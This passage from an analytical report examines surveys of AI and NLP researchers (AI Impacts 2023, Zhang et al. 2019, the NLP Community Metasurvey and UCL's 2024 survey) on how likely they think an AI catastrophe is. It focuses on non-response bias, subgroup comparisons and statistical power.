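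A direct comparison by subfield should be possible, since the survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest and the anonymised data are public. Grace and colleagues used the answers to examine whether progress in respondents' own areas had sped up. Their discussion of catastrophe estimates compares respondents by seniority, venue and amount of prior thought, and refers to other demographic comparisons, but does not discuss subfields. In December 2024 AI Impacts also published a reanalysis of the 2023 round by Ben Weinstein-Raun, with new charts and open-source code. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is another reanalysis, which examines how to fit a curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave for a milestone, and how to combine the curves. Catastrophe estimates are single numbers, so they do not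 need this treatment.

The sample is big enough to make a subfield comparison worthwhile, but it could reveal only fairly large differences. If the 1,321 people who answered the basic question were spread evenly over twelve areas, each area would have about 110. With a standard deviation of 23 points, the difference between two areas would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a gap would have to be at least roughly six points to be significant. For the five-outcome question, which had twice as many answers, the threshold would be a little over four points. The areas would actually be uneven, and the smallest, which probably include AI safety, would have much wider margins of error. Twelve areas also make 66 possible pairs, of which about three would look significant by chance.

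### How much respondents had thought about the issue

Citations and seniority measure a career in AI research, most of which has little to do with catastrophes. More directly relevant, AI Impacts also asked respondents how much they had already thought about the effects on society of machines that surpass humans. The five possible answers ranged from "very little", for people who could not remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", and 7.6% chose it on a similar question about when such machines would arrive.

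Grace and colleagues report that respondents in the 2023 round who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. No other breakdown in that round suggests a gradient. They mention the finding in reply to the suggestion that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. If inexperience with small probabilities inflated the answers, the people who had thought most about the risk should have given lower ones.

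The size of the difference is uncertain because two tables in the January 2024 preprint are inconsistent. One shows that 71% of those who had thought most about the issue gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The other lists a median of 5% for the same group, which would mean that at most half of them answered more than 10%.

A mislabelled threshold would explain the conflict. If 71% is the share who answered *at least 5%*, it is compatible with a median of 5%, and the matching figure for the whole sample is 58%, a modest difference. If the label is correct and the median is wrong, the matching figure is about 38%, and the people who had thought most about the issue were almost twice as likely as the whole sample to give a high estimate. The main text of the 2025 journal version repeats the direction of the result but gives no figure that would show which reading is correct.

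In either case, the group is too small to have produced the survey's overall result. If the 71% figure is right and the group makes up 10.3% of the sample, removing it would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to extremely bad outcomes from 38% to about 34%. AI Impacts made a stricter check with the direct questions, keeping only respondents who had thought about the social impacts "a little" or "very little", and their median was still 5%. The median is a coarse measure for this purpose, as it was for the comparison by sector, but the check shows that a typical AI researcher with no special interest in the subject gives an answer well above zero.

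The survey cannot show what causes the gradient, because it recorded thought and concern at the same time. People who think about a danger may discover reasons to take it seriously, but people who already take it seriously also have more reason to think about it, and those who find the idea absurd may stop early and tick "a little". Respondents also judged for themselves how much they had thought, so a person who had read two books on the subject could choose "a lot" or "a moderate amount".

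### Who is missing

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply. The team compared samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. Company researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with 1,000 or more citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Women and people who had studied in Asia also replied less often than average.

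The figures for company researchers and highly cited authors use different baselines. With an overall response rate of 15%, a group that is 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents is about 65% as likely as average to reply. By this calculation, roughly one in ten company researchers replied, as did a similar proportion of highly cited authors.

The two groups most relevant to questions about expertise and sector are therefore under-represented, but this has little effect on the overall average. The error is

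shift in the mean = *p* × (1 − *r*) × *d*

where *p* is the group's share of the population, *r* is its response rate relative to the average, and *d* is the difference between its mean and everyone else's. Suppose that authors with at least 1,000 citations make up 20% of the population and that their mean catastrophe estimate is 10 points higher than everyone else's. Their answers should raise the overall mean by 2 points. Because they are only 69% as likely to reply, they make up 13.8% of the respondents and raise it by about 1.4 points. The survey's mean would be about 0.6 points too low, so the 16.2% for the basic question in 2023 would become 16.8%. If highly cited authors were 10 points *less* worried, the mean would be too high by the same amount.

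The 69% is an estimate from samples of 369 and 589 people. If a fifth of the population has that many citations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and the error in the mean would be between 0.2 and 1 point. For company researchers, a share of 30% and the same difference of 10 points would give an error of about 1 point. A change of wording makes a larger difference than any of these corrections.

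This calculation assumes that the highly cited authors who replied think like the highly cited authors who did not, and it makes the same assumption about everyone else. Weighting can correct for too few replies from one group, but not for differences of opinion within a group between those who replied and those who did not.

AI Impacts acknowledges that people's opinions make some more likely to take the survey and others less likely. AI safety researchers are often enthusiastic about it, and a handful wrote to check that colleagues had been invited. But few academics work in AI safety, and they make up at most roughly 10.3% of respondents, the share with a particular interest in the subject. Other people avoid the survey because of their views. A "tiny informal poll" suggested that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts thinks the real figure is lower.

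Suppose the 10% is right, all of these people would have answered 0%, and the remaining non-respondents resemble the respondents. The avoiders would then be 8.5% of everyone contacted. Including them would lower the mean on the basic question from 16.2% to about 14.8%. On the five-outcome question, the share who gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 53%, so the median would stay at 5%. That median would fall only if at least about one in six non-respondents were avoiders. The headline result would therefore hold even if a fair number of sceptics avoided the survey, but the margin is not very large.

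Evidence from people who opened the survey is somewhat reassuring about non-response bias. Only about 15% of those who looked at any questions left without answering one. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Almost everyone who started answering finished. However, sceptics may have recognised the organisers from the email and never opened the link.

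Comparisons between groups can mislead if opinion affects participation more strongly in one group than in another. Suppose that, among both highly cited authors and everyone else, half put the risk at 22% and half at 2%, so each group has a true mean of 12%. If the two halves of the less cited group reply at the same rate, the survey mean for that group is 12%. Highly cited authors get more requests for their time, and those who find the topic unimportant may be more likely to ignore the survey. If the worried half of this group were twice as likely to reply as the unworried half, the group's survey mean would be 15.3%, and the results would show a gradient that does not exist. Conversely, if worried senior researchers were too busy to answer, a real gradient could disappear from the results. Public information about citations and employers cannot reveal either problem, because it does not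 include non-respondents' opinions.

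## A 2019 survey that recorded authors' citation records and employers

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues checked whether researchers' citation counts, h-indexes and employers were related to whether they responded. They also tested whether citations and employers predicted respondents' forecasts. AI Impacts later found that highly cited authors and company researchers were less likely than others to answer its 2023 survey.

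The survey team wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, the same two venues that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022, and 524 (20%) took part. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cover the survey's governance questions and give the number contacted as 3,030 and the response rate as 17%. Most people answered in September and October 2019. A technical error had left questions out of some questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. Only 296 people gave usable forecasts about AI progress, mainly because 214 skipped those questions, and 289 of the 296 forecast when HLMI would arrive.

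The team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave forecasts that the team could match with their earlier ones. The team gave this second sample the 2016 definition of HLMI and the main sample the looser 2019 one.

### Who replied

To see how respondents differed from other authors, the team looked up public information about them and about a random sample of 446 non-respondents.

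| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Currently doing a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Works in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Mean year of first degree | 2009 | 2008 |

The differences in h-index, PhD enrolment and academic employment are statistically significant even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Among respondents, the shares working in academia and industry add up to 115%, so at least 15% worked in both. Respondents were about as likely as non-respondents to have an industry job, but more likely to have an academic post (80% against 68%).

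These traits overlap, since PhD students have low h-indexes and work at universities. The team therefore used a regression to estimate how each trait related to taking part, holding the others constant. Researchers with higher h-indexes were less likely to take part (coefficient −0.083, standard error 0.026), and those working in academia were more likely to (0.069, standard error 0.017). The coefficients for year of first degree (0.002, standard error 0.021) and PhD enrolment (0.033, standard error 0.019) were not significant.

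The model's intercept equals the share of respondents in the data, 54%, which suggests that the team standardised the predictors. If so, a person with an h-index one standard deviation above average had about a 46% chance of being a respondent, compared with 54% for a person with an average h-index. The data included only a fraction of the non-respondents, so among everyone contacted this corresponds to a response rate of roughly 15% instead of 20%. Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of response bias, which is a fair judgment about the sample's make-up but not about its members' opinions.

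### What predicted the forecasts

For the answers themselves, the team used citation counts instead of the h-index, and the outcome was when respondents expected HLMI, not how dangerous they thought it would be. The models had the form

log(*T*) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where *T* is the number of years until a respondent sees a 50% chance of HLMI and each *x* is a trait. Raising a trait by one unit multiplies *T* by *e* to the power of its coefficient *b*.

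All three models used data from 289 respondents. Model 1 included gender, years since the first degree and the region of that degree. Model 2 included citations, employer, conference and familiarity with AI safety. Model 3 combined all of these and added the framing of the question and how good or bad the respondent expected HLMI to be for humanity. The framing mattered because the team randomly asked some respondents for the years by which HLMI would reach given probabilities, and others for the probability of HLMI by given years.

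The table shows the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The last column converts those from Model 3 into percentages.

| Predictor | Model 1 or 2 | Model 3 | Change in years until HLMI (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (log) | 0.046 (0.106) | 0.084 (0.113) | +9% (−13% to +36%) |
| Years since first degree | −0.089 (0.077) | −0.070 (0.087) | −7% (−21% to +11%) |
| Works in academia | 0.087 (0.174) | 0.176 (0.177) | +19% (−16% to +69%) |
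| Familiarity with AI safety | 0.140 (0.107) | 0.145 (0.107) | +16% (−6% to +43%) |
| First degree in Asia, not North America | −0.472 (0.229) | −0.495 (0.230) | −39% (−61% to −4%) |
| Asked for years, not probabilities | not included | −0.570 (0.195) | −43% (−61% to −17%) |

The table of results does not give the units for citations, years since degree and familiarity. Judging by the size of the standard errors, the units are probably standard deviations.

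Chance could easily explain the coefficients for research impact, career stage and sector, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out sizeable differences. If company researchers expected HLMI in 40 years, the 95% range for otherwise similar academics would run from about 34 to 67 years. The analysis would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the sectors if academics expected HLMI to take about 64% longer than company researchers did.

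The framing of the question made a larger and clearer difference than any measure of expertise. Zhang and colleagues report the effects of framing and of an Asian degree as 57% and 49%, but they read the coefficients directly as percentages. The correct conversions are 43% and 39%. They also call framing the only significant predictor in the full model, although they mark the coefficient for Asia as significant in their table too. They ask anyone citing these results to mention that none would remain significant after Holm's correction, which adjusts for the number of comparisons.

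Respondents' expectations about whether HLMI would be good or bad had almost no association with when they expected it (−0.028, with a standard error of about 0.12). This is further evidence that timing forecasts cannot be used as a substitute for catastrophe estimates.

### The five outcomes

Across the two samples, 373 people answered the five-outcome question. The medians, with those from 2016 for comparison, were:

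| | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 2019 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

In 2019, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 7%, more than three times the median of 2%. Eleven percent of respondents put all of their probability on the two good outcomes. The median is the probability given by the middle respondent, although the paper's supplement describes it as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", which sounds like a share of respondents.

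Zhang and colleagues did not break these answers down by h-index, citations, career stage or sector. Even if they had, only large gaps would have been statistically significant. About a fifth of all respondents had no academic post, which would be roughly 75 of the 373. If the standard deviation was 23 points, as it was for the 2023 direct question, a gap between them and the academics would have needed to be about six points to be significant, nearly as large as the overall mean. If the standard deviation was half that, which may be closer to the truth for this question, the threshold would be about three points.

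The team analysed a summary score that weighted the value of each outcome by the probability the respondent assigned to it. The values were 2 for "extremely good", 1 for "on balance good", 0 for "more or less neutral", −1 for "on balance bad" and −2 for "extremely bad". The score is a poor measure of how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was, because a person who expects either flourishing or extinction, with equal probability, scores 0, as does a person who is certain that HLMI will make no difference.

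### Why the median was only 2%

The 2019 figure is lower than the 5% that AI Impacts found at the same two conferences in 2016 and 2022. Part of the drop may be due to rounding and chance. Because answers bunch at round numbers, a small change in opinion could have moved the median. With samples of about 350 and 373, the difference between two such shares has a standard error of nearly four points. But the 2019 mean was also half the 14% found in 2022, so rounding cannot explain the whole drop.

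The definition of HLMI is a more promising explanation. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) says the 2019 survey reworded many of the 2016 questions, including this definition. Machines that beat the median worker at 90% of paid tasks are less powerful than machines that beat every worker at everything, so it is easier to imagine humans staying in control of them. The medians fit this account, since the only one below 5% comes from the 2019 survey, in which most respondents saw the looser definition.

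The summary scores show the same pattern, though weakly. People who saw the looser definition in 2019 averaged 0.63, compared with 0.48 for those who saw the stricter one, but the difference of 0.15 is not significant (standard error 0.10). The team also did not assign the definitions at random. Everyone who saw the stricter one had already answered in 2016, and their average score had barely changed from their own earlier answers to the same question (−0.006, standard error 0.092). The rise in the overall score since 2016, from 0.52 to about 0.60, therefore came from new respondents. The looser definition may have raised their scores, but they may also have been more optimistic to begin with.

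Researchers could also have become less worried by 2019 and then more worried again by 2022, as language models improved. The people who answered twice gave stable scores, which is slight evidence against a drop in worry by 2019, but there were only 68 of them. The cause matters less for comparisons within the main sample, where everyone saw the same definition.

### Safety research and trust in companies

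In the ethics and governance paper, Zhang and colleagues report that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Over the same period, the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 5% to 2%. Support for safety research and estimates of catastrophe measure different things. Researchers who consider extinction very unlikely may still want more safety research because medical software makes mistakes or self-driving cars crash, while some who fear extinction may doubt that current safety research would help.

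The survey also asked how much respondents trusted organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. Zhang and colleagues compare academic and industry researchers' trust in individual companies, but do not use h-index or career stage to predict answers on trust or safety research.

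Even the comparison by sector has little bearing on catastrophe estimates, because trusting Microsoft more than Facebook doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks either company's technology is to cause a disaster. Trust can depend on privacy, working conditions or a company's record of publishing its research. Company researchers may also be rating their own employer or a direct competitor, and academics may be rating a firm that funds their laboratory.

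### The same people three years later

Forty-nine people forecast the arrival of HLMI in both surveys, and their combined date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in a sample this small, and it depended on how the team asked the question.

| Question | People | 2016 median | 2019 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 27 | 47 | 40 |
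| Chance of HLMI within 40 years | 22 | 22% | 10% |

The first group became slightly more confident that HLMI would come soon, while the second roughly halved its probabilities. Across all three forecasts each person gave, the change was significant in the second group (*p* = 0.03) but not in the first (*p* = 0.86). Each person saw the same framing both times, so switching formats cannot explain the difference between the groups. It could be due to chance, since both groups were small, or the same change of mind could shift answers in years and answers in percentages by different amounts.

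In the first group, the *mean* number of years until a 50% chance fell from 453 to 125, so some individual answers must have changed enormously. One person lowering an answer by about 9,000 years could produce that drop. Such answers have little effect on a survey's median, but they can distort a regression on individual forecasts, which is one reason to use logarithms.

A stable group average can also hide people moving in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues do not report how closely each person's two answers agreed, but their figures for the 68 people who answered the five-outcome question twice allow a rough estimate. The average score in 2016 had a standard error of 0.086. If each person's second answer had been unrelated to the first, the average change would have had a standard error of about √2 × 0.086, or 0.122. If everyone had repeated their first answer exactly, it would have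 been zero. The actual figure was 0.092. Assuming the answers were equally spread out in both years, the correlation between a person's two scores was therefore about

*r* = 1 − (0.092 / 0.122)² ≈ 0.43

With 68 people, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6. The correlation also measures only the stability of the summary score, and answers about extinction alone could be more or less stable.

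Some of these people probably had good reasons to change their minds in three years. But if all the change were random noise, less than half of the variation in scores would reflect lasting differences between people. Such noise does not push a group's average up or down, but it widens the spread of answers. A survey would then need more than twice as many people to detect a given gap between senior and junior researchers as it would with perfectly stable answers.

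## Natural language processing researchers in a 2022 survey

The NLP Community Metasurvey focused on a single subfield, natural language processing (NLP), whereas AI Impacts and Zhang's team recruited authors from general AI and machine learning conferences. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked for opinions on 32 disputed statements, including one about a catastrophe caused by AI. They report the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023).

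### Who took part

The target population was everyone who, in the previous three years, had co-authored at least two papers at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. The team counted 6,323 such people. The survey drew 480 complete responses, but the published results cover only the 327 from people in this group, who made up about 5% of it.

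This 5% can't be compared with AI Impacts' response rates, because AI Impacts wrote to each author on a fixed list, while Michael and colleagues relied mostly on an open call. They emailed ACL members, posted on Twitter and Slack, and handed out flyers and stickers at the association's 2022 conference in Dublin. They sent personal invitations to only 568 authors, all with at least eight recent papers. LINGUIST List's *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey* encouraged readers to share the survey with their own email lists and lab groups. Respondents most often heard about the survey through Twitter (37%). The team promised to donate $10 for each respondent to a charity that person chose.

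### The statement about catastrophe

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, and the instructions were to choose a weak answer even for a slight leaning. Those who could not take a side could answer that they knew too little, that the question was ill-posed, or that they preferred not to say. Michael and colleagues counted weak agreement as agreement and left non-answers out of their percentages.

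Excluding non-answers, 36% of respondents agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a disaster this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Fewer than 20% gave a non-answer to any given statement, so between 29% and 36% of all 327 respondents agreed. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

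The respondents were not a random sample, and with so few of the 6,323 taking part, self-selection could skew the result much more than chance. The true share who agreed with the statement would be 22% if people who agreed were twice as likely to take part as people who disagreed, and 53% if they were half as likely. Such a strong effect seems doubtful, since most of the survey was about other disputes, such as anonymous peer review and the influence of private companies, and people had little reason to join or avoid it because of their views on catastrophe.

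The wording also affects the result. The statement is hedged twice, since respondents judge whether it is *plausible* that AI *could* cause a catastrophe. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that readers may take "plausible" to mean merely possible or fairly likely. The phrase "decisions made by AI" seems to leave out a person who uses AI to design a weapon, so someone who fears mainly misuse could disagree. A respondent who expects dangerous AI only after 2100 should also disagree, because the statement is limited to "this century".

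Respondents left many critical comments about this statement. Some thought the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about negative effects of AI. This inference is reasonable for negative effects in general, but the comments do not suggest that 36% is too low for catastrophes on the scale of a nuclear war, because respondents who would accept only a milder statement were right to reject this one.

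Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, since people choose a system's training data, design, tests and uses. Someone with this view might disagree with the statement but still fear the outcome it describes. Some people also thought the statement was about AI causing a nuclear war, although it mentions nuclear war only as a measure of harm. They called the idea ridiculous because nobody would give an AI system the "big red button". Others argued that even a system that supplied only a minor warning signal could cause disaster if it made a mistake when countries were already close to war.

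### Career stage, sector and research interests

The paper gives percentages on this statement for only two groups, women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). It refers readers to the survey's results website for other breakdowns, but it contains enough information to set upper limits on the differences by career stage, sector and publication record.

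Michael and colleagues calculated the correlation between belonging to each demographic group and agreeing with each statement, and listed the ten strongest. The weakest of the ten, at 0.19, was between minority status and the catastrophe statement. The analysis included career position, sector and number of publications, so none of these can have a correlation with the catastrophe statement larger than about 0.19. For a yes-or-no trait, a correlation *r* corresponds to a difference in agreement of roughly

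gap = *r* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *q* is the share of respondents who agree (0.36) and *p* is the group's share of the sample. The formula is approximate, because the team's correlations also distinguished weak from full agreement. For minority respondents it gives a gap of 21 points, close to the actual gap of about 23 points between them and everyone else.

For each group, the table shows the largest gap the 0.19 limit allows between that group and all other respondents, and the smallest gap that would have been statistically significant.

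| Group | People | Largest possible gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty and senior managers | 134 | 19 points | 11 points |
| Junior professionals and postdocs | 74 | 22 points | 12 points |
| PhD students | 107 | 19 points | 11 points |
| Academia | 240 | 21 points | 12 points |
| Industry | 72 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 21 or more NLP publications | 126 | 19 points | 11 points |
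| 5–20 NLP publications | 154 | 18 points | 10 points |
| 1–4 NLP publications | 44 | 27 points | 15 points |

These limits are loose enough to allow agreement of 25% among faculty and senior managers and 44% among everyone else, or 47% and 28% respectively. The paper's discussion offers slightly stronger evidence that the gaps were small. It describes significant differences between sectors on other statements. For example, 82% of academics but only 58% of company researchers agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field. It mentions no such difference by sector or career stage for the catastrophe statement, though a ten-point gap could still have gone unmentioned because it was not significant.

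The sample is better suited to comparing career stages than that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents had spent a median of five years in their main area. A fifth of respondents had published their first NLP research before 2009, the earliest in 1985, according to the longer first version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). But seniority overlaps with sector, since almost all of the PhD students were in academia, while company researchers were split about evenly between senior managers and junior staff. A raw comparison of the sectors would therefore partly compare students with people who had finished their training. The survey did not measure research impact, because it covered how many papers respondents had published but not how often others had cited them.

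Respondents ticked every NLP research area that fitted their recent work, about four each, from a list based on conference tracks. The largest areas were machine learning for NLP (129 people) and interpretability, the study of how models work internally (101). Ethics had 43 people and speech had 20. Because respondents could tick several areas, a comparison of ethics with interpretability, for example, would count some people in both groups. The chart of demographic correlations leaves these areas out, so the limit of 0.19 does not apply to them. AI safety was not on the list, so the survey data don't show which respondents were safety specialists.

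### The opinions that went with it

Respondents who agreed with the catastrophe statement were more likely to agree with the survey's three other statements about general AI and its effects. Of those who took a side, 58% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 57% that recent large models were significant steps towards it, and 73% that automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Twice as many respondents considered a change on that scale plausible as considered a catastrophe plausible.

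Among people who expected NLP research to be good for the world, 32% found a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not expect it to be good. But the optimists made up 87% of those who took a side. By these figures, nearly four in five people who found a catastrophe plausible still expected the field to do more good than harm. Michael and colleagues suggest that many of them did not mean a catastrophe was likely, or that they thought the benefits would outweigh the risk. The first explanation is a good reason not to read the 36% as the share of researchers who expect a catastrophe.

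Only 17% of respondents believed that scaling up existing methods, by making models larger and training them on more data, would solve practically every important problem in NLP, and 72% said that the field focused too much on scale. These views were at most weakly correlated with finding a catastrophe plausible. The first version of the paper lists the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the survey, and none of them involves the catastrophe statement. The weakest correlation listed is 0.28, so the correlation between finding a catastrophe plausible and any view on scaling must be about 0.28 or lower. By comparison, the belief that recent models are steps towards AGI had a correlation of 0.42 with the belief that language models can understand language.

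Michael and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together. The catastrophe statement featured most clearly in a set they called "Deep Learning Pessimism". This set also included the views that most NLP research is scientifically dubious, that most work on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future effects will not be good. The catastrophe statement was not among the five strongest items in the sets they called "Scaling Maximalism" and "Concern about Fast Progress".

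This suggests that respondents gave the same answer for two different reasons. Some may have expected AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous, which would explain the positive correlation with progress towards AGI. Others may have distrusted the technology because nobody understands it well, and an unreliable system can make a disastrous decision without being very intelligent. However, the pessimism set explains only 5.2% of the variation in the survey's answers, so few people would match it closely.

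If both routes are real, expertise in language models could raise or lower estimates of risk. A researcher who learns how often models fail may become less worried about AI taking over the world but more worried about AI in military or medical systems.

### What respondents expected their colleagues to say

The survey was a "metasurvey" because it also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Michael and colleagues took the idea from the PhilPapers surveys of philosophers and wanted to find researchers' mistaken beliefs about each other's views. Respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands.

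Respondents guessed, on average, that 37% would agree with the catastrophe statement, and 36% did. They were much less accurate about some other statements. They guessed that 47% would say scaling can solve practically every important problem, when only 17% did, and that 57% would find revolutionary change plausible, when 73% did.

The average guess about catastrophe may have been good only because high and low individual guesses cancelled out. Across the whole survey, people who were only "slightly confident" in their guesses had the smallest errors of any group, and even they missed by an average of 18.5 points.

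Guesses about how popular an answer will be can sometimes indicate which answer is correct. When only a well-informed minority knows a fact, the right answer tends to be more popular than people predict. Michael and colleagues note that this "surprisingly popular" rule has a more mixed record for predictions about the future. The rule wouldn't help with the catastrophe statement anyway, because the gap between 36% and 37% is far too small to favour either side.

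### Comparison with machine learning at large

NLP researchers and other machine learning researchers answered different questions, so the survey does not show whether NLP researchers are more or less worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who answered the basic question put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. If NLP researchers held the same opinions and called a risk "plausible" from around 10% or somewhat higher, about 36% of them could agree with the statement. If they called it plausible from 5%, at least half would agree, so the actual 36% would mean they were less worried than machine learning researchers at large. If they called it plausible only from 50%, no more than about a third could agree, because the mean estimate was 16.2%, so 36% would mean they were more worried.

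The two populations also overlap. About 39% of the NLP respondents worked on machine learning for language, and some of them probably also published at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. A proper comparison would need to ask both groups the same question and recruit them in the same way.

In this survey, which was mostly about other subjects, more than a third of the active NLP researchers who took a side found an AI catastrophe plausible. This makes it harder to argue that only people drawn to AGI conferences or surveys about the future of AI take the possibility seriously.

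The survey also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Michael and colleagues warned in the 2023 version of their paper that opinions on scaling and AGI might have changed since the survey. Among AI Impacts' respondents, the median catastrophe estimate was the same in the rounds just before and after the release. NLP researchers may have reacted more strongly, because ChatGPT could do many of the tasks for which they had spent years building separate systems.

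## University College London's survey of 4,000 AI researchers

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. The AI Impacts surveys instead asked respondents for the probability of a catastrophe, and the NLP survey asked whether they agreed that one was plausible. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the written answers.

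### A wider population

The team found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was in English only and stayed open for a month. The team sent two reminders and did not pay respondents.

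AI Impacts recruited only from six selective venues that year. The UCL population also includes people whose papers no conference had accepted, and vision and language researchers who publish only at their own specialist conferences. Respondents included scientists and engineers from other fields who apply AI tools, and social scientists who study AI. The team did not use arXiv's robotics category, so the survey reached robotics researchers only if they also had a paper in one of the four categories it did use.

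This breadth makes the sample more representative of people who work with AI, but it also makes the label "AI researcher" weaker evidence of expertise. Someone who helped write one paper that used a standard image classifier counts as much as someone who designs new models. Still, 75% of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and another 20% said it somewhat did. O'Donovan and colleagues do not give numbers for each discipline.

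In the final sample, 71% of respondents had a PhD and 77% worked at universities or research organisations, with the rest in industry or the public sector. They worked in 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), and 29% lived in the European Union.

The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey (7,595 people). Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses after checking for completion and consent. Those responses represent 4.3% of the people contacted, which matches the 4% that AI Impacts cites when it argues that its own survey, with a 15% response rate, is more reliable. AI Impacts also objects that the UCL team does not appear to have tried to reduce or measure non-response bias.

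### What respondents wrote

The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read 10% of them and drafted 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and assigned each answer up to three categories. The table shows the seven most common worries, followed by existential risk and some related categories. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

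| Category | Share of answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 201 |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | 193 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | 59 |
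| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

Existential risk came sixteenth, but its rank depends on how finely the team divided the topics. The basic AI Impacts question covers extinction and severe disempowerment together, while the UCL team put them in separate categories. One answer in the disempowerment category was "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases", which is close to the outcome AI Impacts asks about. The unspecified safety category includes the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", whose author may well have been thinking of extinction.

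The last five categories in the table add up to 12%. Because one answer could belong to several of them, the share of people who raised at least one was between 4% and 12%. The upper figure is slightly larger than the share for malicious use. It is also generous, since a worry about alignment can be about biased medical software, for example. However, the count could also miss people in the malicious use category who were thinking of engineered pandemics.

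In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that she was the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper does not report how often two coders would have agreed on how to classify the same answer, which matters most when the boundaries between categories are this unclear.

The low response rate may have skewed the 3.4% figure, but existential risk would still be a minority answer if people who would name it had been half as likely or twice as likely as others to take part. The true share would be 6.6% in the first case and 1.7% in the second.

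### Comparisons between groups

O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' written worries by gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, and attitudes to the public's understanding of AI, but not by research area or career stage.

Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was consistent between academia and industry, but does not give the two percentages. Because only 126 people gave such answers, the survey could detect large differences between groups but might miss small ones. The table assumes that 3.4% of every group named existential risk and that people who wrote an answer resembled the whole sample. Its last column shows the smallest gap between two groups that would be statistically significant.

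| Comparison | Approximate group sizes | Expected to name existential risk | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research organisations / other employers | 2,860 / 860 | 97 / 29 | 1.4 points |
| PhD / no PhD | 2,640 / 1,080 | 90 / 37 | 1.3 points |
| Job mostly involves AI / involves it less | 2,790 / 930 | 95 / 32 | 1.4 points |
| Two of twelve equally large research areas | 310 / 310 | 11 / 11 | 2.9 points |

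The survey would therefore probably have shown a difference if company researchers had named existential risk twice as often as academics. It would have missed a difference as small as 3% versus 4%, especially as the 860 people with other employers include public sector staff. A comparison by research area would have been close to useless, because with about eleven answers per area naming existential risk, one area's share would have to be nearly double another's before chance became an unlikely explanation.

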